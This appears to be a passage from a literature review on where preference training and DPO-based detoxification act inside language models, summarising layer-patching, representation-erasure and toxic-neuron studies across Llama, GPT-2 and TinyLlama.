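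*Alignment is Localized* (2025) describes copying the activations of whole layers between Llama-3.2-1B and a version trained on human preferences. The middle layers had a causal effect on whether the model behaved as the training rewarded, while early and late layers were largely unaffected. The paper concludes that the change is directional rather than diffuse. This doesn't necessarily contradict the distributed account, because thousands of small changes to neurons can add up to a shift in one direction, as in Lee and colleagues' offset. The study also concerns human preferences in general, so it doesn't test how DPO reduces toxicity.

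Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) changed the training objective in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*. Their method trains a small classifier to tell toxic from harmless continuations by the model's activations, while training the model to make the two indistinguishable. In GPT-2 small, this lowered toxicity on the paired test data to 0.096, compared with 0.151 for DPO. They report that it changes toxicity-related neurons deeper in the network than the other methods they tested. If so, DPO leaves those neurons almost intact because of how it trains a model, and other kinds of preference training may not do the same.

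The location of toxic neurons may also vary between models. Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, compared how five models with 1 to 3 billion parameters respond to toxic and neutral text. One of their methods selected mostly the first few layers in TinyLlama but layers 19 to 23 in Llama-3.2-3B. They did not compare models before and after DPO, so their results don't favor either account. But the results make it risky to assume that a mechanism found in GPT-2 medium will be the same in other models.
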